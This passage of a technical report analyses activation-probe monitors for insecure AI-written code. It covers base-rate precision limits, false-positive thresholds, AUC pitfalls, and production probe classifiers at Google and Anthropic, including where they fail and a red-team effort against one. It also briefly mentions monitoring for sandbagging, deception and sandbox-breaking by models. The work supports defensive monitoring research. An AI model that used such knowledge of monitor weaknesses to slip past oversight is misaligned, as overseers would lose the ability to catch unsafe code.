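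Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a much higher result on the 435 PrimeVul pairs from *Security Is Relative* (2026). In that paper's system, one agent extracts the relevant code, a second writes a specification of how the code should behave, and a third judges the code against it. The system got both functions right in 64% of pairs, nearly three times REVA's share. Its accuracy on single functions must therefore be at least 64%, and would be 82% if it gave both functions the same verdict in every other pair. REVA's tie with VulTriage is thus weak evidence that probes can match the best reasoning systems.

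### Stronger reviewers and machine-checked proofs

Researchers are also using newer reviewing models to look for flaws that static analyzers rarely detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which a program breaks unstated rules for how it should behave, and found that the simplest methods worked best. A missing permission check is a logic bug, and access control was one of the analyzers' weakest areas in the study by Charoenwet and colleagues.

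Machine-checked proofs can rule out a type of flaw instead of estimating how likely it is. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

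The proofs start from fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every input up to a set limit, rather than only the ones a fuzz test tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that these proofs cover inputs under 64 MB in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar end-to-end proof for a Linux program on x86, a much more widely used type of processor.

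A proof covers only the property that someone has specified. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that AI has made proofs easier to write, so the main difficulty is now choosing the right specification and assumptions. For example, the vulnerable `find_account` function from the first section can return every account in the database without crashing, so a proof that it never crashes would not reveal the SQL injection. Ruling out the injection would require specifying which accounts each request may return.

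## What error rates would an activation monitor need?

REVA, the monitor that Lbath and Amini tested, flagged 60% of the vulnerable functions and 40% of the safe ones. Half the functions in that test were vulnerable, so 60% of the alerts were right. In ordinary code, safe functions far outnumber vulnerable ones, so the same error rates would produce mostly false alarms. If 5% of functions are vulnerable and a monitor catches 60% of them, it can flag only about 0.35% of the safe ones, compared with REVA's 40%, for nine out of ten alerts to be right.

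### From error rates to precision

Precision depends on the base rate *p*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*. Among *N* functions, *pN* are insecure, and the monitor flags a share *r* of them, which gives *prN* right alerts. The other (1 − *p*)*N* functions are safe, and the monitor flags a share *f* of those. Dividing the right alerts by all alerts cancels *N*:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

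A monitor with REVA's error rates, run on 1,000 functions of which 50 are insecure, would catch 30 of the insecure functions and also flag 380 of the 950 safe ones. Only 30 of its 410 alerts would be correct, a precision of 7.3%. The table repeats the calculation for the other two base rates from the section on AI agents' code.

| Base rate | Right alerts | False alerts | Precision | Alerts per real flaw | Insecure share of unflagged functions |
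|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 150 | 300 | 33% | 3 | 18% |
| 5% | 30 | 380 | 7.3% | 14 | 3.4% |
| 1% | 6 | 396 | 1.5% | 67 | 0.7% |

The number of alerts per real flaw is 1 divided by the precision. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) uses this number to measure a reviewer's effort and calls it "overhead".

The last column can make a weak monitor look good. At a 5% base rate, 96.6% of the functions that the monitor clears are safe, compared with 95% of all functions.

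The same formula is simpler when written in odds:

odds that an alert is right = odds that a function is insecure × r / f

At a 5% base rate, the odds that a function is insecure are 1 to 19. REVA's ratio *r*/*f* is 1.5, so the odds that an alert is right are 1.5 to 19, which is again a precision of 7.3%. If the ratio is 1, an alert carries no information and precision equals the base rate. Many language models have ratios close to 1 when they give written verdicts on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. For 37 of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, the difference between recall and false positive rate was too small to distinguish from zero.

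### The base-rate fallacy

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare, which people often forget. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 sick people but also gives a positive result for 9,999 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

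Axelsson wrote mainly about software that watches a computer network for attacks. He assumed a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attacks, each affecting ten records, so two records in 100,000 belong to an attack. Even if the software catches every attack record, its false positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of the alarms are right. Axelsson compared the 1 in 100,000 requirement with published tests and found that a few detectors came close, but several had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

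Insecure functions are much more common than attack records, so the problem is less extreme for an activation monitor. But high recall alone would not solve it. In Axelsson's example, cutting recall from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to 58%. If REVA caught every insecure function but still flagged 40% of the safe ones, its precision at a 5% base rate would rise only from 7.3% to 11.6%.

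*HALLMARK* (2026) found the same pattern in language models that check citations. If 2% of citations are bad, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's alerts would be right. Some models caught at least 89% of the bad citations, but their precision would be below 3% because they also flagged more of the good ones. The paper points out that a tool with a higher ratio of recall to false positive rate has higher precision at any base rate. A balanced test can therefore show which of two monitors is more precise, but not whether either is precise enough.

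Published precision figures need the same care because they depend on the share of tested functions that are vulnerable. The detector in *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) flagged 82 of 100 vulnerable functions and 86 of 102 repaired ones, a precision of 48.8%. If 5% of functions were vulnerable, the same error rates would give a precision of 4.9%, slightly worse than picking functions at random. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested models only on vulnerable functions, so precision had to be 100%, as the paper acknowledges.

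### How low the false positive rate must be

Solving the formula for *f* gives the highest false positive rate that still reaches a target precision *q*:

highest f = r × p / (1 − p) × (1 − q) / q

Counting alerts gives the same answer. If 50 of 1,000 functions are insecure and recall is 60%, the monitor raises 30 correct alerts. At 90% precision, it can raise at most 3.3 false alerts, or 0.35% of the 950 safe functions. The table gives the limits for a monitor with 60% recall, using targets based on what developers accept.

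| Target precision | Basis for the target | Limit at 25% base rate | Limit at 5% | Limit at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Acceptable to 90% of Microsoft developers surveyed | 1.1% | 0.17% | 0.03% |
| 90% | Google's rule for code review | 2.2% | 0.35% | 0.07% |
| 80% | Goal of Coverity's makers | 5.0% | 0.79% | 0.15% |
| 70% | Coverity's makers saw trouble below this | 8.6% | 1.4% | 0.26% |
| 50% | Half of all alerts are right | 20% | 3.2% | 0.61% |

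REVA's 40% false positive rate is twice the highest limit in the table. At a 5% base rate, it would have to fall by a factor of about 13 for REVA to reach 50% precision, and by a factor of 114 to reach 90%, without any loss of recall.

Even a target of 50% true alarms may be too low. Axelsson cites research suggesting that most operators of power stations, paper mills and ships lose faith in an alarm system when half of its alarms are false.

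Google's target is stricter than the table implies because the limit in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* also includes correct warnings that developers ignore. A monitor with no false alarms would still reach the limit if developers ignored a tenth of its alerts. For checks that stop a program from compiling, Google's limit is zero, which rules out any monitor that estimates risk.

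The limits on the false positive rate rise in proportion to recall. Raising recall from 60% to 100% would raise the limit for 90% precision at a 5% base rate from 0.35% to 0.58%. The limits also fall roughly in proportion to the base rate, which may be below 1% in some projects. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives the example of one vulnerability per 500 C functions in code by experienced developers. At that rate, a monitor with 60% recall would need a false positive rate of 0.12% for half of its alerts to be right, and 0.013% for nine out of ten.

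A reference solution in SusVibes has about nine functions. If all nine were safe, a monitor with a 40% false positive rate would raise three or four false alarms per task. At a 0.35% rate, it would raise about one every 32 tasks.

Showing that a monitor meets such a limit takes many safe examples. REVA's test had 435 safe functions, so a single false alarm would amount to 0.23%. The calculation in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that gave a minimum of 59 examples for a 5% limit comes from finding the smallest *n* that satisfies

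(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

A false-positive limit of 0.35% requires at least about 850 independent safe functions, and a limit of 0.07% requires about 4,400. With only that many, the threshold has to be set at the highest score among them, so one unusual safe function could raise it enough that the monitor misses most flaws.

### Why AUC does not answer the question

AUC gives equal weight to every pair of an insecure and a safe function. The precision of a monitor with a strict threshold depends on a much smaller group, the few safe functions with the highest scores. Two invented monitors, both with an AUC of 0.90, show how much this can matter:

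- **Monitor A** scores 80% of the insecure functions above every safe one. It scatters the other 20% at random among the safe functions.
- **Monitor B** scores 10% of the safe functions above every insecure one, perhaps because they handle untrusted input and do so correctly. It scores all the insecure functions above the remaining 90%.

With the right threshold, monitor A catches 80% of the flaws without any false alarms. Monitor B catches no flaws until its threshold is low enough to flag 10% of the safe functions, so if 5% of functions are flawed, its precision can't exceed 34%.

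AUC is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false positive rate. Axelsson drew such curves for intrusion detectors and noted that a useful detector's curve has to rise very sharply at the left edge. If the highest tolerable false positive rate is 0.35%, the other 99.65% of the curve's width covers unusable thresholds.

Changing a probe's training data can also raise AUC while lowering recall. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compared training on equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages with training on far more ordinary messages than spam. When the probes were trained on at most ten spam examples and tested on messages from a different source, the unequal mix raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031.

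AUC does determine precision if one also assumes the shape of the scores. If the scores of safe and insecure functions follow bell curves with equal spreads, a monitor with 60% recall needs these AUCs:

| Target precision | 25% base rate | 5% base rate | 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Wiryadi's probes had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.85 on familiar types of flaw, which is enough only for 50% precision at a 25% base rate. Melo and colleagues found an AUC of about 0.65 for isolated C functions, which is too low for any entry in the table. Meeting a value in the table would still prove little, because the values assume that a monitor's scores follow bell curves. Under that assumption, Monitor B's AUC of 0.90 would suffice for 50% precision at a base rate somewhere between 5% and 25%, but its scores don't follow bell curves because they include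 a cluster of high-scoring safe functions.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) avoided these problems in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, which introduced the PrimeVul dataset. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 0.5% of the safe functions, then reported the share of vulnerabilities it missed. The full test set had 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones. At this limit, the five open models they trained on PrimeVul missed 89% to 92% of the vulnerabilities.

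Standard measures did not reveal the failure. The five models were about 97% accurate, but so is a detector that flags nothing. F1 can also rank two models in the wrong order. On the older BigVul dataset, StarCoder2 had a higher F1 than UnixCoder (68% versus 65%), but it missed more of the vulnerabilities at the 0.5% limit (69% versus 62%).

Limiting the false positive rate to 0.5% does not guarantee useful precision, which also depends on recall and the base rate. CodeBERT, which had the highest recall of the five models at that limit, caught 11% of the vulnerabilities. With these error rates, 54% of its alerts would be right at a 5% base rate, but only 18% at a 1% base rate.

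### Repaired functions and ordinary safe code

Because the safe functions in REVA's test were repaired versions of vulnerable ones, its false positive rate there may be far from the rate on ordinary safe functions. The results that Ding and colleagues published make it possible to calculate both rates for the same model at the same threshold. These are the figures for StarCoder2 after training on PrimeVul:

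| Functions in the test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 12% | 0.64% | 50% |
| Vulnerable functions and their repairs | 10% | 9.4% | 5.5% |

The model would look nearly usable from the first row, at least for a team willing to miss most flaws, but worthless from the second. All five models had a similar gap, flagging 9% to 14% of the repaired functions but only 0.6% to 1.1% of the full set of safe functions.

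Ordinary safe functions are easier to clear partly because many differ clearly from vulnerable ones. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) found that language models did not significantly outperform a simple classifier on PrimeVul's imbalanced data, even though the classifier used only numerical code metrics, such as a function's size or complexity. A small, simple function is less likely to be vulnerable, so a detector can avoid many false alarms without recognizing any flaws.

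REVA's false positive rate might therefore be much lower in everyday use. If ordinary functions scored as far below repaired ones as they did for the five PrimeVul models, and the scores followed bell curves, REVA would flag about 7% to 8% of all safe functions at its current threshold. Precision at a 5% base rate would then rise from 7.3% to about 30%.

The same bell-curve calculation gives a less optimistic estimate for the linear probe that Shan and colleagues tested mostly on ordinary functions. A stricter threshold would lower its recall from 74% to 60% and its false positive rate from 26% to about 15%, so its precision would be 17% at a 5% base rate. Both precision estimates are higher than 7.3%, but neither reaches 50%.

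REVA could also do worse on ordinary code. If it responds to added checks, as Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes seemed to, it could flag many functions that have no checks because they need none.

Paired-ranking results, such as Wiryadi's win-rates, cannot be used in the formula because a ranking has no threshold and so gives no recall or false positive rate.

The formula also relies on classifying every function as either insecure or safe. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* rejects this classification because whether a function makes a program vulnerable can depend on code elsewhere. It instead scores a detector by whether at least one of its written findings matches the known vulnerability. An activation monitor that gives only a score can't be evaluated this way because it has no written findings. The function-level calculation is still a reasonable guide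 to how many alerts a developer would have to read, but some of the labels it relies on will be wrong.

### Static analyzers under the same formula

Static analyzers have to meet the same limits. The table applies the formula to checks from earlier sections. An analyzer's alert counts as correct if the flagged unit was insecure, whatever the reason for the alert, except in the CodeQL row, where the alert had to identify the flaw.

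| Check | Safe code in the test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 25% | Precision at 5% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVA | Repaired functions | 60% | 40% | 33% | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| Linear probe, Shan and colleagues | Mostly ordinary functions | 74% | 26% | 49% | 13% | 2.8% |
| SAGE | Mostly ordinary functions | 32% | 3% | 78% | 36% | 10% |
| CodeQL | Small test programs | 29% | 21% | 32% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
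| Commercial analyzer, Lipp and colleagues | Mostly ordinary functions | 53% | 15% | 54% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Flawfinder | Mostly ordinary functions | 30% | 5% | 67% | 24% | 6% |

None of these checks reaches 50% precision at a 5% base rate. At a 25% base rate, SAGE comes close to the 80% precision that Coverity's makers aimed for, but it catches only a third of the flaws. SAGE's low false positive rate may not carry over to other code, since it flagged most of the safe files in the newer PreciseBugs dataset.

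The table can't be used to rank monitors against analyzers, because the tests used different code and the checks ran at different thresholds. If the linear probe's scores follow bell curves, its recall can be estimated at each analyzer's false positive rate. It would catch about 36% of the vulnerable functions at Flawfinder's rate, compared with Flawfinder's 30%, and about 60% at the commercial analyzer's rate, compared with that analyzer's 53%. Differences this small could easily come from the datasets. The analyzers' recall also includes coincidental warnings, which a developer would probably dismiss.

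With measurements from real projects, we don't need to assume a base rate. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran four static analyzers, five specialized detectors based on language models, and two general coding agents on 24 active open-source projects or modules. Of 6,442 sampled warnings, 5,896 were false, so only 8.5% were correct. They used the coding agent Codex to help label the warnings and checked a sample by hand. The share of false alarms varied widely, with reported lows of 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java.

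### When is an alert worth checking?

Developers' tolerance is one way to set a target for precision. Cost is another. If checking an alert costs *C*, and finding a real flaw avoids an average loss of *L*, then

expected gain per alert = precision × L − C

so an alert is worth checking if

precision > C / L

Suppose a developer costs $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes per alert, the middle of the range that Du and colleagues give for Tencent. Each check then costs $25. With REVA's error rates and a 5% base rate, the developer checks about 14 alerts to find one flaw, at a cost of $342. Checking the alerts therefore pays if *L*, the average loss avoided by finding a flaw, is more than $342. That is a small loss for a serious vulnerability, but *L* also has to account for flaws that nobody would ever exploit. If an attack would cost $100,000 and has a 0.5% chance of happening, *L* is $500.

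The monitor also has to do better than checking functions without it. Among the 590 functions it does not flag, 20 are insecure, so checking them all costs $738 per flaw found. Checking every function is worthwhile if *L* is above $738, and checking even the flagged ones loses money if *L* is below $342, so the monitor changes the decision only when *L* is between these amounts. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.35%, the range would widen to $28–$1,208.

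At an *L* of $500, the cost rule requires a precision of only 5%, while developers typically want 80% or more. The rule assumes that the developer examines the 400th alert as carefully as the first. If developers stop reading alerts after many false alarms, they will miss the correct ones too. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma for network alarms, where acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

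Developers' tolerance for false alarms depends partly on how easy an alert is to check. When Christakis and Bird asked developers whether they would be more willing to deal with false alarms that were easy to recognize or false alarms in critical code, 55% chose the ones that were easy to recognize. An activation monitor that gives only a score makes false alarms hard to recognize.

Automatic checking lowers the required precision much further. The language-model filter at Tencent cost 12 cents per warning. If *L* is $500, a 12-cent check is worthwhile when the precision of alerts is above 0.024%. At a 1% base rate, even flagging functions at random would give a precision of about 1%.

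A filter also raises the precision of the alerts people see. The best version at Tencent kept 88% of the real bugs and 6% of the false alarms. If it did equally well on the monitor's 410 alerts, about 26 true alerts and 23 false ones would remain, and precision would rise from 7.3% to 53%. Recall would fall from 60% to 53%, and the filtering would cost $49. This estimate is optimistic because the Tencent filter started from warnings that included the bug type and line, while the monitor would give only a score.

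But if the filter is this cheap and accurate, the monitor adds little. Running the filter on all 1,000 functions would cost $120 and, at the same error rates, find about 44 of the 50 flaws instead of 26, with a precision of 43%. Running the monitor first would save $71 but miss 18 flaws that the filter alone would catch.

A monitor saves more money when the second check is expensive. VulAgent cost up to 31 cents per function, and some of the language-model detectors that Li, Jiang and colleagues tested cost up to $1,248 per project. Lbath and Amini plan to use REVA to send only high-risk functions to a reasoning agent or to a system that tries to prove a flaw exists by exploiting it. They would consider this a success if REVA and the agent together found more vulnerabilities than the agent alone with the same number of expensive checks.

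## Who could run an activation monitor, and what could a weak one do?

Activations exist only on the machine that runs the model, so whoever runs the model controls access to them. The provider of a closed coding agent could monitor its model as it writes, but customers could not because they receive only the text. Lbath and Amini note that REVA cannot work through a provider's usual interface for the same reason. A customer who wants an activation monitor has to run an open model, either to write the code or to review what a closed agent has written.

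### What each arrangement can see

| Arrangement | What the monitored model has processed | What it has not processed |
|---|---|---|
| A provider monitors its closed model as it writes | The request, the conversation and the files the agent opened | Files the agent did not open, and later edits by people |
| A team monitors an open model as it writes | The same | The same |
| A team runs an open model as a reviewer | The finished code and any context the team adds | Usually the request, the conversation and the writer's reasoning |

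The provider could run a monitor with the least extra computation, because its model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate checker would take about 8 billion. But customers would depend on the provider to pass on the alerts and to choose a threshold that suits their code.

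With a reviewer, the team makes these choices itself and can also check code from any source, including code that people wrote. The models that Wiryadi probed each ran on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, which a company can rent. Supplying the reviewer with context takes more work. Lbath and Amini could retrieve the surrounding project for only 84% of their training functions. For the rest, the reviewer saw just the function and Semgrep's findings.

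Attackers can also use open models. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable vulnerability direction could make it easier for anyone, whatever their purpose, to decide which code to search for flaws.

### Probes in production

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a detailed account of activation probes for their commercial models. These probes are built to detect harmful requests, not flawed code. They aren't designed to raise an alert when a user asks for the `find_account` function from the first section, even if the model writes the version with the SQL injection.

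Google's probe checks a user's prompt for requests to help with cyberattacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash processes it. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a long harmless passage can't dilute a short harmful one. The table compares this probe with asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the same prompts.

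| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security prompts flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks hidden in a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe used less than one ten-thousandth as much compute as the language model and was about as accurate on short prompts. It flagged harmless security prompts nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. This resembles the results on PrimeVul, where detectors flagged repaired functions far more often than ordinary ones. The harmless security prompts include requests to review code for vulnerabilities, so this probe must not flag requests for the same kind of check that a code monitor would perform.

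The researchers also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified the cases it scored very high or very low, and Gemini classified the uncertain 8% in between. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. These findings informed the probes that Google has since added to Gemini.

Anthropic's system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic trained from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the second classifier's at 45%.

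Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of real traffic from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe sent on. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design that ran a full classifier on everything. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness.

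The researchers do not report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, so precision is unknown. But nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. A rate that low would meet almost every target in the earlier calculations for code monitors.

This success is weak evidence that a code monitor could do as well. The subject and wording of a long exchange usually show whether it is about making a weapon, but a few characters can make a database query unsafe. Even within code, Melo and colleagues' probes were much better at telling types of flaw apart than at telling vulnerable functions from secure ones.

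Anthropic's newer safeguards also target misuse. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Claude Opus 5 has a two-stage cyber safeguard, in which a probe screens all traffic and a language model examines the conversations the probe flags. The safeguard blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs but allows such searches in source code, a change that Anthropic also describes in the model's July 2026 system card, its official safety report. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as measures to prevent misuse.

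Other monitoring concerns how the models behave. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, overtly malicious actions or long-term deception. An agent can forget a permission check without doing any of these things.

Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities, watches projects as they change and tracks whether anyone fixes the findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Pogorelec does not say that it reads activations. A provider could run an activation monitor for insecure code without announcing it, so the published cases don't rule one out.

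### What an alert tells its recipient

For the vulnerable `find_account` function, the checks described so far would give a developer very different amounts of information. The probe scores are invented.

| Check | Content of the alert |
|---|---|
| Bandit | Possible SQL injection in line 3, low confidence |
| Taint-tracking analyzer | Data from the web request in line 2 reaches the database call in line 4 |
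| Probe for insecure code in general | Score of 0.80 for the function |
| Probe for one type of flaw | Score of 0.80 for SQL injection |

With only a general score, the developer has to search the whole function, but a second probe could suggest the type of flaw. Melo and colleagues trained probes to distinguish pairs of flaw types, and in seven-billion-parameter models these probes had an average AUC of 0.91. Similar memory errors were harder to distinguish, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.72. But they trained and tested these probes only on vulnerable functions. Given a safe function, such a probe would still output a flaw type, which could make a false alarm more convincing.

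There is little evidence on whether a probe can locate the flaw. REVA does better when it weights tokens unequally, so Lbath and Amini conclude that the evidence probably lies in a few tokens. They do not report whether the tokens with the most weight fall on the faulty line. The password example from Wendlinger and colleagues is encouraging but comes without a success rate. SPLASH ranked the vulnerable statement first more than half the time, but it uses a model's token probabilities instead of a probe.

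Anthropic's probe produces a running score, so it can show roughly where an exchange became suspicious. But during training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one unusually high score would not flag a harmless exchange. That averaging might hide a flaw like the one in `find_account`, where the vulnerable and repaired versions differ by only a few characters.

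Some flaws consist of missing code, so there is no faulty token to flag. For example, a function might copy memory without first checking the size. A model that reads from left to right can't detect the omission until it reaches the copying instruction or later, so the highest token score might fall several lines below where the check belongs. If the missing check is a permission check that the project normally makes in another file, there may be no part of the function that stands out.

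### Ordering a review queue

A signal too weak to justify interrupting a developer may still help reviewers decide what to examine first. Melo and colleagues suggest using their signal to rank code for human review, and Wiryadi's longer-term goal is a reviewer that marks changes worth a second look. The score only changes the order of the work, so nobody has to accept or dismiss an alert.

The table shows what this could achieve with 1,000 functions, 50 of them insecure. It uses REVA's error rates on PrimeVul and assumes that the scores of safe and insecure functions follow bell curves with equal spreads.

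| Functions checked | Flaws among them, ranked by the monitor | Flaws among them, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 200 | 18 | 10 |
| 410 | 30 | 20.5 |
| 700 | 42 | 35 |

The 410 functions are the ones REVA would flag at its published threshold. Checking them instead of a random 410 would cover nine or ten more flaws. The relative gain is largest at the top of the list, where the first 100 functions contain twice as many flaws as a random 100. But a team that checked only those 100 would leave 40 of the 50 flaws unexamined.

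Random choice is also a weak baseline. A team could easily sort functions by length, since larger ones are more likely to contain a vulnerability, or start with those that have the most analyzer warnings. Lbath and Amini do not compare REVA with a ranking by length. If the highest scores go mainly to long functions, the table also overstates the gain, because reviewers would have to read more lines to cover the same number of functions.

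### Sending risky functions to a costlier check

Suppose a team follows Lbath and Amini's plan to send only high-risk functions to a second, more resource-intensive check, and that check finds 80% of the flaws it receives. It would find 24 flaws in the 410 functions REVA flags, compared with about 16 in a random 410. Checking all 1,000 functions would find 40, so the monitor would cut the number of second checks by 59% but miss 16 flaws they could have found.

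The real loss would be smaller if the monitor tends to miss the same difficult flaws as the second check, because screening would then remove little that the second check would have found. It would be larger if the monitor mostly misses flaws that the second check finds easily, such as those that require reading several files.

Google and Anthropic escalated much smaller shares of their traffic, 8% and 5.5%. If REVA sent on only its highest-scoring 5.5%, the second check would receive 55 functions containing six or seven of the 50 flaws, compared with about three in a random 55. REVA's ranking is therefore too weak to limit the second check to so few functions without missing most of the flaws.

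The second stage of Anthropic's system also corrected errors by averaging the scores of a probe and a separate classifier. This corrected more errors than averaging two classifiers, because the probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. REVA gained much less when Lbath and Amini combined scores from two reviewing models. Accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with the better model alone, which suggests that the two probes often made the same mistakes. A probe and a reasoning agent might complement each other better, but REVA's published results do not include that combination.

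Strong second checks already exist. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 known vulnerabilities, and Pogorelec reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of them. That figure measures only recall, so it does not show how many safe functions the model would flag.

### Comparing code before and after a change

Probes do best at ranking two versions of the same function, so Melo and colleagues suggest using them on changes in code review.

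Their win-rate of 87–88% comes from test pairs in which one version was always vulnerable, so it doesn't measure how well this would work. Most changes to real code neither introduce nor remove a flaw, yet nearly every change will move the score a little. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes introduce a flaw, and the score rises for 44 of them and for half of the 950 harmless changes. A monitor that flagged every rise would raise 519 alerts, of which only 8.5% would be correct.

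Flagging only large rises in the score should do better. To choose the cutoff, a team would need to know how much ordinary changes move the score, and Melo and colleagues had no such data. The only collection of ordinary rewrites they mention has 16 C++ examples.

The score could also move in the wrong direction if a probe treats added code as a sign of safety, as Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes seemed to. Coding agents add code all the time. If an agent added a flawed feature to a function, such a probe might rate the function as safer than before.

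Real changes also often affect several functions. Wiryadi matched each vulnerable function with its repaired version by file and name, and averaged the score differences. The win-rates were 62–69% across all 234 vulnerabilities with unfamiliar types of flaw, including those whose repairs changed several functions. This was about the same as for single functions. The average had to leave out functions without a counterpart, which in practice would exclude every function an agent had just created.

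### Upkeep

A probe works only with the model it was trained on. Its weights apply to particular positions in that model's activation vectors, and the same position does not have the same meaning in another model. The two models' vectors may also differ in length.

The best layer to read also varies by model. Wiryadi's selection procedure chose layer 7 for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, layer 11 for the smaller Qwen model and layer 21 for the larger one. Reading the wrong layer can ruin the score. In the model that Melo and colleagues examined most closely, the vulnerability direction at layer 27 was nearly unrelated to the stable direction in the earlier layers.

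Training a new probe is fairly easy if the labeled code is still available. A team can run the same functions through the new model, save the activations and fit the probe again. REVA's probe has only 570,000 parameters. Its accuracy was nearly the same with three reviewing models, so replacing the model need not change the results much. Minor technical changes may not matter. When Lbath and Amini ran one model with its numbers stored in a different format, cross-validation accuracy differed by only 0.3 points.

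The threshold also needs checking, because a small shift in scores can greatly increase false alarms. A monitor with 60% recall and a 0.35% false positive rate has 90% precision when 5% of functions are insecure. If every score rises by half a standard deviation after an update, and the scores follow bell curves, recall rises to 77%, but the false positive rate quadruples to 1.4% and precision falls to 74%. The team would have to measure the false positive rate again on hundreds of safe functions not used for training.

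A provider that monitors its own model would have to repeat this work with every release. Anthropic, for example, described Opus 5 in July 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. A team with an open reviewer can keep the same model and probe for as long as it likes, even if it switches coding agents, because the reviewer's activations depend only on the text it reads.

But the code being reviewed also changes, and REVA was less accurate on newer functions even with the same reviewing model. Lbath and Amini plan to have REVA learn a separate threshold for each project and type of function, which would require examples from each project.

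A probe can fail badly on input unlike its training data. In the Gemini study, a simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much. Google's researchers avoided that expense by changing how the probe combined tokens, and they could verify the improvement because they had long prompts with labeled attacks. A team whose agent starts writing longer functions or using a new framework would need labeled flaws in that kind of code to check whether its monitor still works.

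Static analyzers need upkeep too. New libraries require new rules, and an update can change the error rates, as Tang and colleagues found for CodeQL. But a developer can read a changed rule and see why a warning has appeared, whereas the only way to learn how a refitted probe has changed is to test it again.
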